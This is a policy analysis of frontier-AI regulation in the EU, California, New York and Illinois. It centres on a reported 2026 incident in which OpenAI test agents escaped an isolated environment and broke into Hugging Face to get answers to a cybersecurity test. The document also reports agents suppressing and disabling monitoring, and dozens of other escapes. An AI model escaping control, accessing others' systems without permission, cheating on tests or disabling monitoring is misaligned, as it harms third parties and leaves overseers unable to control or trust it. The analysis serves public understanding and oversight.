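In the European Union, duties for developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024 took effect in August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A code of practice, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers who follow it must write a safety framework and a report on each model and, with some exceptions, have outsiders test their models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on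 safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million.

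| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Testing by outsiders under the code, with exceptions |
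| Express power to take a model off the market | No | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that unknown autonomous AI agents had attacked it earlier that week, Fortune reported. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They had escaped from a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

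Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications. According to the state's later account, reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

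It was close to the situation that legislators had in mind when they wrote about models evading their developers' control. Yet the state said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho. The Act's four definitions of a critical safety incident show why it would reach that view:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt.
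2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Five datasets are a long way from 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
3. Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control, but again nobody was hurt.
4. A model's use of deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

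Only the fourth leaves much room for argument. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, and a test of hacking skill may not count as a test designed to make a model deceive its developer. But the state would still have had to show that the agents used deception and that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents broke out of a test to cheat on it, which could be read as meeting those requirements or as falling short of them.

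Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original bill. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. Such incidents included those in which a model acted on its own "other than at the request of a user". OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had increased, but it would have had a harder case to make. Both companies announced the break-in, but the veto left the timing and content of the announcements to them.

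The European code might also have reached further. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. It is less clear how far this applies to a test version, because the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market.

### Counting bodies or counting break-ins

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's own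 security.

SB 53's trigger depends mostly on how much harm a model causes. OpenAI's depends on what the model does, much as Illinois's biometric law applies when a company scans a finger without consent, whether or not anyone later steals the print. The two triggers catch different events:

| Event | SB 53 as it stands | OpenAI's proposed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Agents copy another company's confidential files; nobody is hurt | Probably no report | Report |
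| Agents switch off the developer's own monitoring and go no further | Report only if they used deception and the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | No report |
| A model gives expert help with a biological weapon that kills 60 people | Report | No report |
| Agents try to enter a bank's systems and the bank blocks them | Probably no report | Depends on how a regulator reads "could" |

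The second event is plausible. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A rule limited to break-ins at other companies would not cover this, even though a developer that cannot see what its agents are doing may be less able to prevent the next break-in.

A reporting trigger based on harm focuses officials' attention on serious events, and developers cannot easily dispute that somebody has died. But whether harm occurs depends partly on luck. The same agents, under the same poor supervision, might have found a hospital's control system instead of five datasets. Reporting rules are meant to ensure that the government learns of the danger before that happens, and a rule triggered by injury does this only by chance.

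A trigger based on conduct gives earlier warning but may produce far too many warnings. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of problematic behaviour by AI agents. If 20,000 of these required a report and each report took an official an hour to read, the reading would occupy about ten people for a year. Many reports would describe minor incidents, such as an agent opening a file it should not have. A state could ask for a short notice of any unauthorised entry into an outsider's systems and a full report only for the worst cases, but someone would still have to define which cases those are.

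### Suing under older laws

SB 53 did not prevent lawsuits over the break-in. On 29 September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Lotz, it sought a court order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI to access other people's computers without authorisation or to continue unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public.

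LASST relies partly on California's computer crime law, which is triggered by conduct, namely knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing someone or something to access it, without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group also cites a state law in force since January 2026, which bars a defendant that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

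LASST will probably find it hardest to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The new law removes one defence, but LASST must still address what people at OpenAI knew about the agents' actions, and OpenAI says it found out from the victim. LASST argues that staff or officers either knew or were wilfully blind, because the company had disabled safeguards and set its agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. If a court accepts the wilful blindness argument, developers will gain little from failing to monitor their own tests, but if it rejects the argument, poor monitoring may be a defence.

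California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI and served the company with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. According to Xinhua, his complaint says OpenAI admitted that agents escaped its control in tests more than 80 times. OpenAI had told the public about 27 of these escapes. The complaint also says the company answered the subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

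Those two numbers are better evidence for compulsory reporting than the break-in is. Hugging Face would have announced an attack on its own systems whatever the law required. The dozens of other incidents became known because an official had the power to ask about them. The figures come from the state, though, and an "incident" may be anything from a major intrusion to an agent that briefly strayed outside its test.

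According to press accounts, the complaint rests on two grounds, public nuisance and unfair competition, both much older than SB 53. They let Bonta ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away any profits from the practices, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. He is also seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the company and the foundation linked to it. If the judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $200,000 per defendant. If the judge instead counted each person misled by a false safety claim, a million people would bring the total to $2.5 billion per defendant.

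OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after the July attack. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is fair, and it is also a reason for a rule that applies to every developer without waiting for one attorney general to pick a case.

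### How much further should the law go?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a much stronger federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The power to block training would apply at an earlier stage than anything in the state laws, and would resemble an FDA hold on a drug trial that has not begun.

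David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase describes regulation that ends up serving the industry it was meant to control, often by burdening new competitors. Anthropic does have something to gain, because a company with thousands of staff can accommodate resident evaluators more easily than a company with fifty, and a rule that slows every developer tends to keep the leading ones ahead. But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which a company seeking only protection from rivals would be unlikely to want. The charge would be stronger against a law that let established developers design the tests. The charge is also a reason to read OpenAI's proposed definition closely, because its suggested trigger covers break-ins at other firms but not failures confined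 to OpenAI itself.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make a more cautious case for regulation in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They warn that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but that the harm may already have happened if they wait for proof. They propose trusting companies to design their own precautions, making them disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it. Later laws can then build on what the state has learned.

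The argument suits a field in which nobody yet knows which precautions work, and it resembles Schuett and colleagues' advice to begin with principles. But it is a generous description of SB 53, which relies heavily on trust, requires no audit, and has a reporting rule that did not cover the break-in that most needed verifying. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Several people who wrote or advised on the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, which shows how few people have the expertise that verification needs.

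Opponents of the state laws object more to states setting the rules than to the requirement to publish a framework. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer told Congress that a patchwork of state rules would put the United States at a disadvantage against China, and that California and New York lawmakers should not dictate policy for the whole country. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state AI bills impose costs far beyond the state's borders, which the Constitution limits. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The constitutional argument is uncertain because in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farmers affected were in other states.

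State laws on frontier models also differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests. Levi and colleagues call the state laws an "emerging patchwork", but Davis Wright Tremaine finds the three "substantially harmonized" and says they have in effect set a national standard. Legislators estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported, so a developer is unlikely to write a separate framework for the other 47. A common standard answers the complaint about confusion but not Thierer's other complaint, since voters in Texas had no say in it.

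The Trump administration wants Congress to override these state laws. An executive order of December 2025 promised a national framework, which the White House released in March 2026. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) describes the framework as a call for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would replace state rules. It also notes that two earlier attempts in Congress had failed. In one, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties opposed another attempt in November 2025, according to the California Attorney General's Office. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed neither the framework nor the Great American AI Act, a draft national law.

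A national law could lower the standard or raise it. If Congress replaced the states' laws with only voluntary commitments, state attorneys general could no longer hold a developer to its own framework. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may already let developers report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's, provided that the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rule also breaks California's law.
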